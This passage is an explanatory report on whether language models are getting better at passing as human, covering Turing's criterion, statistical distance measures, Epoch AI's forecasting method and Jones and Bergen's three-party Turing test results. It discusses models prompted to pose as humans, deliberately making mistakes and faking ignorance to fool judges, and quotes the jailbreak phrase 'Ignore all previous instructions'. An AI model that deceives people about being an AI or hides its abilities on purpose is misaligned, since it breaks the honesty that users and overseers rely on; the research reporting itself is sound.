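# Are language models still getting better at passing as human? Evidence and measurement

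## What passing as human means, and what a plateau would be

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models learn from text that people wrote, so their output resembles human writing, and researchers have long wanted to know whether people can tell the difference when they exchange messages with a machine or read a page of its output. In short text chats, people now often cannot. Judges frequently picked the machine over the real person in experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2026, according to PsyPost's news report *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Yet much of the chatbot text that the public sees is still easy to recognise, which raises the question of whether the imitation has stopped improving.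 The answer depends on what counts as imitation and which aspect of it is supposed to have stopped improving.

### Models, assistants and prompts

Developers make a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, they feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, such as web pages, books, forum arguments and computer code. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After many such adjustments, the developers have a base model, which can only continue text. It has no fixed style and continues whatever it is given in the same style, whether that is a recipe or a badly spelled quarrel between two strangers.

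The public rarely uses base models. In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer that people or other programs rate highly. This produces an assistant, which answers a question that a base model might have followed with more questions. The assistant keeps an even, courteous tone, declines some requests, and usually admits to being an AI when asked. Little of this training aims to make it sound like a particular person, or like people in casual conversation.

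Every test involves a model together with a prompt (the instructions and other text it receives before replying) and settings such as how much randomness goes into choosing each fragment of text, how long a reply may be and how many seconds pass before it appears. A persona prompt describes the kind of person the model should play, sometimes down to slang and typing habits. This makes a large difference. According to Newswav's *AI can finally pass the Turing test better than a human*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human only 36 per cent of the time when Jones and Bergen gave it no explicit instructions to adopt a persona, and far more often when they did. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but are less good at working out what that takes, which is the information the persona prompt provides.

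So a score in such a test measures the model and its prompt together. If next year's score is higher, the model may have improved, or someone may have written a better prompt. Researchers call getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompting or further training, "elicitation". A low score may reflect poor elicitation as easily as a poor model.

### Turing's criterion and Turing's prediction

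The experiments all descend from a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. This version is usually read as a game between a machine and a human, in which the interrogator must say which is the human.

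Researchers now call the interrogator the judge, the two hidden players witnesses, and the arrangement a three-party test. They report the result as a win rate, the share of paired tests in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Random guessing produces a win rate of 50 per cent.

Turing's criterion is a comparison and contains no number. Let *m* be the share of games that interrogators get wrong when a machine plays, and *h* the share they get wrong when a man plays against a woman. The machine does well if *m* is at least as large as *h*. If men manage to mislead the interrogator in 20 games out of 100, a machine with a win rate of 20 per cent has met the standard, and if men manage it in 45 then the machine needs 45. (These figures are invented.)

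Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. That corresponds to a win rate of at least 30 per cent for the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters of the test, which only the prediction fixes. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33 per cent of the judges at a competition that it was human, and reports that it had passed the Turing test confused the prediction with the test. The same encyclopedia entry gives reasons to doubt that the chatbot met even the prediction, because the trial was very small and a program called PC Therapist had fooled half of its judges in 1991, a result that no one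 could rely on.

Scholars still disagree about how to score the test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists accounts that take the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark, accounts that require the machine to convince judges more often than chance, and accounts that go back to the comparison with the man and the woman. It also records that in 1952 Turing expected a machine to need at least 100 years to pass his unrestricted test. This counts against the first reading, which would mean that he doubled his estimate within two years. He may have changed his mind, but it is more natural to take the 1950 figure as a milestone on the way to passing.

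Turing also granted that the machine's best strategy might be something other than behaving like a person, but he thought the effect unlikely to be great and assumed that the machine would try to give the answers a person would naturally give. Where that assumption fails, a machine can win more often without imitating people more closely. In this report, fidelity means how close a system's text is to what people would write in the same situation. A system with perfect fidelity wins half its tests, because the judge has no basis for choosing between it and the person. A machine that wins 70 per cent is therefore no closer to human text than one that wins 50. It has instead succeeded in fitting the judges' idea of a person better than the actual person did.

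### Four things to name

"Passes as human" is an incomplete description without whom the machine imitates, who judges it, how long the judging lasts, and whether the judge is trying to detect it.

The easiest way for a machine to pass as human is to imitate a person of its designers' choosing. The judge only has to believe that the witness is some human being, so the designers can pick a convenient persona. Goostman's programmers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its flawed English and the gaps in its knowledge. A narrower target is the writer of a given kind of text, such as a hotel review or a school essay on a set book. The narrowest is one known person, when the judge can compare the machine's writing with years of her letters. A machine could succeed completely at the first target and fail badly at the last.

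Turing's prediction was about a judge he called an "average interrogator". Someone who reads machine text every day may notice things that the average interrogator misses, and so may a detector, which is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges, and a machine that passes with one group does not necessarily pass with the other.

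Turing did not require his test to have a fixed length, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and interrogators might play until they felt confident. The length matters because a judge who gets more text has more chances to notice something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a cleverly designed but unintelligent program might fool almost anyone for five minutes.

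Whether a machine passes as human also depends on how suspicious people are. ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, struck many ordinary people as intelligent for quite long periods, but they were not trying to unmask it. Turing's interrogator, by contrast, knows that one of the two players is a machine. Most encounters with machine text outside the laboratory are closer to ELIZA's, since someone skimming comments under a news story, for example, is not trying to work out which ones a machine wrote.

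Suspicion can also spoil a test. In 1952 Turing described a version in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, and he worried that jurors would answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Such a jury would identify every machine but also mislabel every human, so its success against machines can't be interpreted without knowing how often it mistakes humans for machines. The three-party test avoids this problem by making the judge name exactly one of the two witnesses as human, but a suspicious judge can still ask, "Are you a machine?" A program that will not lie then fails, however well it writes. An assistant whose developers trained it to be honest about what it is may fail for this reason alone.

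A fully specified claim might be that a particular model, given a particular persona prompt, is judged to be the human in half of its five-minute three-party chats against adult strangers, when the judges are members of the public who know that one witness is a machine. This is clumsy, but another researcher could check it and repeat the test with next year's model.

### Three claims about a plateau

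"Imitation has plateaued" can also mean at least three things. A test may have reached its ceiling, the point at which it can no longer register improvement. The systems companies release may have stopped getting better at imitation. Or the underlying models may have stopped, so that no prompt or further training would make the newest model imitate people more closely than its predecessor could. Only the last two are plateaus, because a plateau is a real halt in improvement. The first concerns only the test and could be true however much the models were still improving.

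Suppose a company trains one new model a year for three years. Researchers write an equally careful persona prompt for each model and run three-party chats lasting either five minutes or an hour. They also show readers a page written by the company's public assistant, used as released, next to a page written by a person, and ask which page the person wrote. All the win rates below are invented.

| Test | First model | Second model | Third model |
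|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute chat, persona prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One-hour chat, persona prompt | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| One page from the public assistant | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first row looks like a plateau because judges were guessing from the first year onward, so the five-minute chat could not show whether later models were any closer to human. The hour-long chats give judges more to go on, and the advantage they get from it shrinks with each model. The five-minute test has therefore reached its ceiling while the underlying models are still improving. The released system, however, has plateaued at imitation. The company has post-trained all three models into the same brisk, tidy assistant, and the last row shows that readers spot it as easily in the third year as in the first.

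The three claims also differ in how hard they are to establish. Researchers can detect a ceiling by running a harder version of the same test and seeing whether the scores spread out again. They can check for a plateau in released systems by sampling the products each year with their ordinary settings. A halt in the underlying models is much harder to show, because flat results may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt or further training.

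### Quality, creativity and capability

The best-known plateau claims concern things other than imitation, though they are easily mistaken for claims about it. Turing's sample dialogue shows why the two should be kept separate. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines: "I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by exactly 100. Neither reply accomplishes the task, but both are excellent imitations of an ordinary person. Turing makes the point explicitly when he considers the objection that an interrogator could expose the machine by its perfect arithmetic. He answers that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. Jones and Bergen suspect that their persona prompts worked partly in this way, by leading the models to slip up as people do.

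Greater ability can therefore make a machine easier to spot, unless it also hides some of that ability. But greater ability can also help a machine pass, because choosing the right mistakes takes some knowledge of the mistakes people make. We cannot tell from a general capability score which effect is larger.

The argument in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is hard to apply to passing as human because its evidence covers exam knowledge and puzzle solving. In the April 2024 article, Marcus plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. He found large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then a small step to GPT-4 Turbo. He recognized that a model scoring 85 out of 100 can gain at most 15 points, so he also looked at the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections, where models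 still had plenty of room to improve, and found the same pattern. His method is good, and researchers studying imitation could copy it. But the models he covered are now several generations old, and he did not test whether judges could tell a machine from a person.

The claim about creativity comes from a preprint by Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta, which the University of Essex publicised in *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse* (2025). They gave 14 models two standard exercises, which were to think of as many uses as possible for an object and to list ten words as different from one another as possible. They found that the models had not generally improved over two years and that GPT-4's performance had fallen by 43 to 49 per cent, although a preview of GPT-4.5 scored highest. The models did better than 60 to 80 per cent of people, but only 0.28 per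 cent of their responses were as good as the top tenth of human responses.

That last pair of figures bears indirectly on imitation. A program that matched people in general would beat about half of them and land in the top tenth one time in ten. These models were above average but almost never outstanding, which suggests that their answers varied less than people's do. A higher creativity score would not by itself have brought them closer to the human pattern, nor would a lower one necessarily have taken them further away. Similarly, even if language models produced nothing but "AI slop", a view Hanel mentions, that alone would not distinguish them from people, many of whom also write slop.

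Zhang and colleagues claim in their title that machines are still getting better at imitating humans, rather than levelling off. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems and ran 72,191 tests on them. Only three of their six tasks concern whether a machine's words can pass for a person's (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation). The other three involve vision, such as estimating colours.

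## How far a model's text is from human text, in mathematical terms

Statisticians define fidelity exactly by treating human text and model text as two probability distributions. Take a fixed situation, such as a message from a colleague asking "How was your weekend?" People would send many different replies, some much more often than others. Let P(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen person sends exactly the reply *x*, and let Q(x) be the probability that the model sends it, given its prompt and settings. The model has perfect fidelity if P and Q are equal for every possible reply. Because P describes people in general, the model need not match any particular person. If the goal were to imitate one known person, P would be the distribution of her replies.

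### What an ideal judge can do

The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of replies. The set might be all replies with an exclamation mark, or all replies under five words. TV also equals half the sum of the differences over single replies:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no reply in common. Suppose that only three replies exist, with these invented probabilities:

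| Reply | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine, thanks" | 50% | 20% |
| "Too short" | 30% | 30% |
| "It was lovely!" | 20% | 50% |

The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so TV is 0.3.

Now someone tosses a fair coin, shows a judge either a person's reply or the model's, and asks which it is. An ideal judge knows both columns of the table and names whichever source produces that reply more often. She answers "person" to "Fine, thanks" and "model" to "It was lovely!", and she guesses on "Too short". She is right with probability ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5), or 65 per cent. The general rule takes one more piece of arithmetic. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them, so adding up the larger of P(x) and Q(x) over all replies gives 1 + TV. Halving this for the coin toss gives

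probability of a right answer = ½ + TV/2

No judge can beat this figure, however expert, and neither can a detector, if the text is all they have to go on.

Seeing both texts side by side, as in a three-party test, cannot lower an ideal judge's score, because she could ignore one text and be right as often as if she had seen only the other. With the replies in the table, it raises her score from 65 to 69.5 per cent, because "Fine, thanks" next to "It was lovely!" is stronger evidence than either reply alone.

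A machine with a win rate of 70 per cent can also be detected. Reversing the judges' verdicts would give the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and an ideal judge of the same transcripts would do at least as well.

### Prediction loss and the gap per token

Nobody can do this sum for a page of text, because there are too many possible pages to list and nobody knows the probability that a person would write any one of them. But developers routinely measure a related quantity, how well a model predicts text that people have already written.

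A language model predicts text in fragments called tokens. Its penalty at each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 nats if that probability was 1, 0.69 nats if it was ½, and 4.6 nats if it was 1/100. The average penalty per token is the model's loss, which training reduces.

The expected penalty for a whole text is the cross-entropy of P and Q:

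H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

Even a perfect model would pay something, because people are not perfectly predictable. What it would pay is the entropy of human text, H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x). The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)] = H(P, Q) − H(P)

KL is zero when the model matches people exactly and positive otherwise, so no model can have an expected loss below the entropy. In the weekend example, the cross-entropy is 1.30 nats and the entropy is 1.03 nats, so the KL is 0.27 nats.

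*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains that the same subtraction works token by token. A model's loss per token minus the entropy per token of human text is its KL gap per token. These gaps add up because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A text of *n* tokens with an average gap of *g* therefore has a total KL of *n* × *g*.

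### The gap over a whole text

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects this total to what a judge can do:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If a model's gap is 0.02 nats per token and the judge sees 25 tokens (about 21 words of English at Liu's rate of 0.85 words per token), the total gap is 0.5 nats. TV is at most the square root of half the total, which is also 0.5, so an ideal judge is right at most 75 per cent of the time. If a later model halves the gap to 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 0.5 nats only after 50 tokens, so the 75 per cent limit holds for text twice as long.

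Once KL reaches 2 nats, the inequality tells us nothing more than that TV is at most 1, which is true of any two distributions. With a gap of 0.02 nats per token, this happens at 100 tokens. A second standard inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), stays below 1 for any finite KL and limits the judge's accuracy to about 96.5 per cent at 2 nats. The judge can still fail when neither inequality limits its accuracy. For example, a model that could never produce one very rare human sentence would have an infinite KL and still be almost impossible to detect.

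The 75 per cent limit also assumes that the judge sees one text at a time. When the judge compares a human text and a model text side by side, the limit depends on KL(P‖Q) plus KL(Q‖P), the gap measured on the model's text instead of on people's. If KL(Q‖P) were also 0.5 nats, the limit would rise to about 85 per cent.

Liu estimated a gap of 0.14 nats per token for a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At that rate, the 75 per cent guarantee covers fewer than four tokens, and the bound guarantees nothing after about 14. The mathematics is sound, but it guarantees almost nothing about a chat of ordinary length with a model of that size. The bound is mainly useful for showing how the length covered should change as the gap shrinks.

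### The Direct Approach

The research institute Epoch AI built a forecasting method on this relation. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used it to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could do work such as scientific research. They reasoned that if experts cannot tell a model's papers from those of scientists, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists. The method gives only an upper bound on the computation needed, because a model can be competent without being humanlike, just as a program can play Go superbly but unlike a person. Measuring whether a model passes as human requires only the test of indistinguishability, not the inference to competence.

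The Direct Approach, as Epoch AI calls it, starts from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and that people usually name after their model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and L approaches E, the "irreducible loss". Barnett and Besiroglu treated E as the entropy of human text, which makes the sum of the last two terms the KL gap per token.

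They then imagined an ideal judge who reads one token at a time. She starts at even odds between human and machine, and at each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. She stops when the odds reach a threshold, such as 10 to 1 either way. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by the size of the gap, so the expected reading length is roughly ln 10 divided by the gap. She needs about 115 tokens with a gap of 0.02 and about 230 with a gap of 0.01. In any single reading the odds won't move steadily, because some tokens favor the wrong answer.

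Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average length of output needed to tell the model from a human. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can distinguish from other grandmasters only after 250 moves. Few games last that long, so within a single game the program's play would be very hard to tell from a grandmaster's.

Barnett and Besiroglu use a slowdown factor to represent how far human judges fall short of the ideal judge. A judge with a slowdown of 10 moves her log-odds a tenth as far at each token as the ideal judge would, so she needs ten times as much text. They show that a judge who notices only a tenth of the evidence would also need ten times as much text on average.

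The last step is to use the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much computation reduces the gap to a given size. Liu's rule of thumb is that 100 times the computation doubles the length of text a model can write before it is detected. Assuming a slowdown of 10, he put GPT-4 at about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A scientific paper of 4,000 words would take about two billion times GPT-4's computation and cost about 200 years of world output. He concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. But the result is extremely sensitive to the exponent that relates computation to the gap. Liu used about 0.154, and raising it to 0.2 would reduce the multiple from two billion to 14 million.

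Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* reached a far more optimistic result than Liu by adding projections of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and rising investment. Its default settings gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, by 2030. Epoch AI presented this as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' considered view. The two forecasts differ mostly in their assumptions about money and algorithms, and neither is evidence on whether readers can still tell a model's text from human text.

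### Objections and later revisions

The estimate of entropy matters most, because the gap is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the model's loss and the entropy of human text. For GPT-4's compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.83 nats per token, of which 1.69 is E, the estimated entropy. If the true entropy were just 4 per cent below E, the gap would be about 50 per cent larger and the survival length about a third shorter.

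E may be too high. A commenter on Barnett's blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E is only the loss that one kind of model approaches on one collection of text. Barnett agreed, adding that E would equal the entropy for a sufficiently flexible class of models, but that limits on how much preceding text a model can use probably prevent this. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1951 that English stops becoming more predictable after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, and their results support the concern about context limits. In many kinds of text, the uncertainty was still falling at 10,000 characters. Liu converted E to 0.54 bits per character and found that most other methods gave something near 0.8, but this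 doesn't settle whether E is too high, because nearly all of those estimates are upper bounds and they come from different texts.

The formula's other constants have also been corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed DeepMind's data from its published graphs and found that the reported constants did not fit the data. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had introduced a substantial bias. When Convergence Analysis, in *Now this is forecasting*, put the corrected constants into Epoch AI's code, the forecast date for transformative AI moved earlier. Convergence Analysis also found the interactive model fairly sensitive to the slowdown factor and to the length of text over which a model must escape detection. Epoch AI's list of changes to the interactive model ends in March 2024, a month before the replication appeared.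 Its entries include a bug fix, new growth rates, and an adjustment to reflect that the method gives an upper bound.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) has since confirmed DeepMind's advice on how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text. That division does not depend on E, so the result does not support reading E as the entropy of human text. The shape of the formula also remains an assumption, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) acknowledges while listing several alternatives.

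The slowdown factor is little better than a guess. Epoch AI took its median of 53 from an internal poll, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Liu got 5 to 14 by comparing the speed of players in a public game, *Human or Not?*, with that of an ideal judge facing GPT-4. The players chatted for two minutes and then said whether their partner was a person or a bot. By his count, they were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens. But the bots ran on several models, most with unpublished training figures, and the players could ask questions, whereas the ideal judge only reads.

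Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90 per cent sure who wrote it. Liu pointed out that nobody can calculate how well an ideal judge would do on human text, because the probabilities behind human text are unknown. He suggested having people tell apart text from two language models instead, because both models' probabilities are available.

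Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubted that slowness is the right description. Judges who knew they were slow could correct for it. He guessed that they also make errors, mistaking some evidence of a machine for evidence of a human. The live tests seem to support him. Jones and Bergen's judges often systematically preferred the machine, which would require their beliefs to move in the wrong direction. A judge who is merely slow might do no better than chance, but would not show that preference.

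Sempere was also uneasy about modelling language as "ergodic", which means roughly that one sufficiently long sample represents the whole. He wondered whether a paper with a new discovery fits that description. The method also assumes that the statistics of the text stay the same wherever one starts reading. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that natural language does not strictly meet these conditions, but defend them as a useful approximation. Sempere's more practical concern was that a model may be nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally write something that is obviously not human. An average gap describes such a model badly, because a judge could read pages with almost no evidence and then identify the model from a single sentence.

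### Why lower loss need not mean more human output

Developers measure loss on text that people wrote, but a judge sees text that the model wrote, which also depends on the settings that control generation. Suppose a model predicts the weekend replies perfectly, giving "Fine, thanks" its true probability of 50 per cent. If its operator turns the randomness down to zero, it will send "Fine, thanks" every time. Its predictions will still match people exactly, but the TV between its output and theirs will be 0.5. Post-training also changes what the model generates, usually towards the habits of an assistant, so the base model's loss is a poor guide to the released product's text.

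The average reader cannot use most of the gap that an ideal judge can. Suppose that people choose between two interchangeable phrasings equally often and a model picks the first 55 per cent of the time. After 1,000 such choices, an ideal judge would identify the source about 94 per cent of the time by counting, but a person would notice nothing. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) accounts for this limit by defining two sources of text as indistinguishable if no test up to a given complexity gives noticeably different results on them. A model could meet that standard for every human reader and still be far from human text in TV.

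A small difference in probability may also be obvious to a reader. An odd, over-polished phrase might add very little to the loss but show at once that a model wrote the text. However, much of what a model learns late in training concerns facts rather than style. When a biography reaches the subject's year of birth, a model that has learned the year has a far lower loss at that token than one that hasn't, but a wrong year looks just as human to a reader who doesn't know the right one. We therefore can't tell from a fall in total loss which kind of error the model has stopped making.

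The kind of text the loss covers also matters. The Chinchilla constants come from internet text. Barnett accepted the objection that scientific papers may follow a different curve. Text messages between friends, which are probably a small part of any training collection, may also follow a different curve.

### Predicting words as readers do

Some research compares models with people as readers rather than as writers, and by that measure the improvement does seem to stop. People slow down at words they do not expect, so psycholinguists test how well a model's surprisal at each word predicts reading times. Surprisal is the same negative log-probability that makes up the loss. Research in the late 2010s suggested that models that were better at predicting text also predicted reading times better. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior* (2020)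 still found the best fit among deep transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. But simple n-gram models, which use only the last few words, fit reading times better than their skill at predicting text would suggest. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that the fit of one family of models peaked after about two billion tokens of training and then got worse, even as the models kept getting better at predicting text.

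In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) tried to explain the peak. They used published snapshots of three Pythia models, including some from early in training, and trained several tiny versions of GPT-2 themselves. Their human data came from three collections of eye movements and one in which readers pressed a key to reveal each word. To measure fit, they predicted reading times from baseline features of the text, then added surprisal and recorded how much the predictions improved.

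Aoyama and Wilcox suspected a short phase of training in which some attention heads, the parts of the network that draw on earlier words, become specialised. Some link grammatically related words, and others find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what followed it. In the first experiment, the peak in fit came at about the same time as this phase, although the timing varied across models by a factor of about a thousand. One of the eye-movement collections, MECO, did not show the pattern, and they note known problems with its data.

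They tried to establish the cause, with mixed results. When they disabled heads one at a time, no link between a head's specialisation and its effect on the fit remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on the new attention patterns. Penalising the grammatical patterns generally left models with a better fit at the end of training, and on one collection the fit kept improving past the usual peak. Penalising the copying patterns helped less consistently, and many of the penalised models still declined somewhat. In the abstract they claim to show that the phase is responsible, but in the conclusion they call their findings on what exactly does the damage "somewhat inconclusive", which seems the fairer description. The largest model in the study had 410 million adjustable values, tiny by current standards, and all the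 texts were in English.

Aoyama and Wilcox discuss earlier work that plausibly explains the decline. Larger and longer-trained models become too good at predicting rare words and names, perhaps because they have memorised them. A reader who has never heard of a minor politician will pause at his name, while a model trained on thousands of news stories may give it a high probability. That makes the model a worse stand-in for a single reader, but it doesn't make the model's text less like human text, because the journalists who wrote those stories used the name.

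## Live conversation tests with human judges

A judge in a live chat, unlike someone reading a finished text, can ask about whatever she expects a machine to get wrong. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) of the University of California San Diego reported 1,023 five-minute games of this kind. They released a first version of the paper in March 2025, more than a year before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it, so the games cover models released by early 2025. A later replication added GPT-5.

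### Two chats at once

The judge had two chats open side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. She wrote first in each, and everyone sent one message at a time, of at most 300 characters. The machine's replies were delayed according to the length of the messages, because an instant answer would have revealed that it was a machine. After five minutes, or sooner if she was ready, the judge chose which one she thought was human, marked her confidence on a slider and typed a reason. The median chat contained eight messages, so the judge typically decided after about four replies each from the person and the machine.

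Jones and Bergen ran the games with two groups. The 126 UCSD undergraduates took part for course credit and were 20.9 years old on average. The other 158 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and averaged 39.1 years old. Everyone played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness, without learning after each round whether the verdict was right.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they couldn't have told even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 might only have meant that they weren't paying attention.

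Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt by trying five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study, then keeping the prompt and the two models that did best. The prompt told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They then tested the prompt with those two models in new games, with hypotheses registered in advance, so a lucky run in the exploratory study could not inflate the final figures. They tried only five prompts, so another might have done better.

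The comparison prompt, which had no persona, still told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts also supplied the rules, recent news and facts that the human players would share, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses at UCSD. So "without a persona" does not mean a public assistant with its ordinary settings.

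### What the persona changed

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

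The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though both could converse fluently about almost anything. The judges' comments on ELIZA help explain this result. Many picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." By 2025, a helpful and articulate manner apparently hurt a machine's chances as much as ELIZA's clumsy replies did.

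Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, provided that ELIZA's win rate is significantly below 50 per cent. This rule is lenient when there are few games. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen also tested the stricter claim that a system beats real people. GPT-4.5 with the persona did so in both groups, while Llama with the persona did so only on Prolific.

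All six systems did worse against the undergraduates, Llama by about 20 percentage points with or without the persona. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang or where to eat on campus. They also found that the students were more accurate with all but one type of question. But the students served as both judges and human witnesses. A livelier human witness lowers a machine's win rate just as a sharper judge does, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

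### What the judges asked

Most judges simply chatted. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent of games and checked its awareness of its situation, for instance the weather or the game's interface, in 13 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined. (A game could count under several headings.)

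Judges were most often right when they did something odd, such as hitting keys at random or writing nonsense words, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message like "Ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges tried either tactic. Such messages may work because they differ from the conversations the model has learned to continue, but the judges who thought of them may also have been better at the game to begin with. Jones and Bergen could not tell which explanation was right. An experiment would have to assign tactics to judges at random to find out.

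Questions about the weather and about human experiences were the least effective at identifying machines. People have written a great deal about what it is like to be in love, for example, and the models trained on that writing.

Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 27 per cent concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error, and 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation. Many judges wrote only that they could "just tell". Judges were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness handled questions or what the witness did not know. Ignorance was a good sign that a witness was human. To pass as human, a machine therefore has to fake ignorance convincingly and on the right subjects.

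No characteristic of the judges predicted accuracy in both groups. Judges who reported knowing more about language models, or using chatbots more often, were not reliably more accurate. This is weak evidence about real experts, because the knowledge was self-reported and the judges were ordinary members of the two groups. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists, rewarding correct answers, and letting judges practise with feedback.

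### Fifteen minutes

In the five-minute games against Llama, judges were right more often when the game lasted longer. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study in which every game lasted 15 minutes and nobody could stop early. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, completed 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per chat. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

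GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59 per cent), Llama won 84 of 151 (56 per cent), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17 per cent). GPT-5's win rate was above chance, with borderline significance after correction for multiple tests. Llama's did not differ significantly from chance.

Only Llama and ELIZA played games of both lengths, so they offer the fairest test of the extra ten minutes. Among Prolific participants, Llama fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA from 27 to 17. Chance alone would produce a drop as large as either about one time in ten. Two such drops together are harder to attribute to chance, and they are what one would expect if judges learn more from longer chats. However, the judges in the later study had also had more months to get used to chatbots. GPT-5's 59 per cent is not directly comparable with GPT-4.5's 76 on Prolific, because both the model and the length of the game changed.

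Jones and Bergen conclude that their original result did not depend on time pressure. That seems right for Llama, which judges still could not reliably identify after 15 minutes. They leave open what would happen after an hour or more.

### What a win rate above 50 per cent means

Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona picked the real person in 27 per cent of games, so reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in 73 per cent. The judges were responding to a real difference between the machine's chat and the person's, but they took it as a sign that the machine was the human.

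That accuracy implies that the total variation distance between pairs of chats with the human on the left and pairs with the human on the right is at least 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46.

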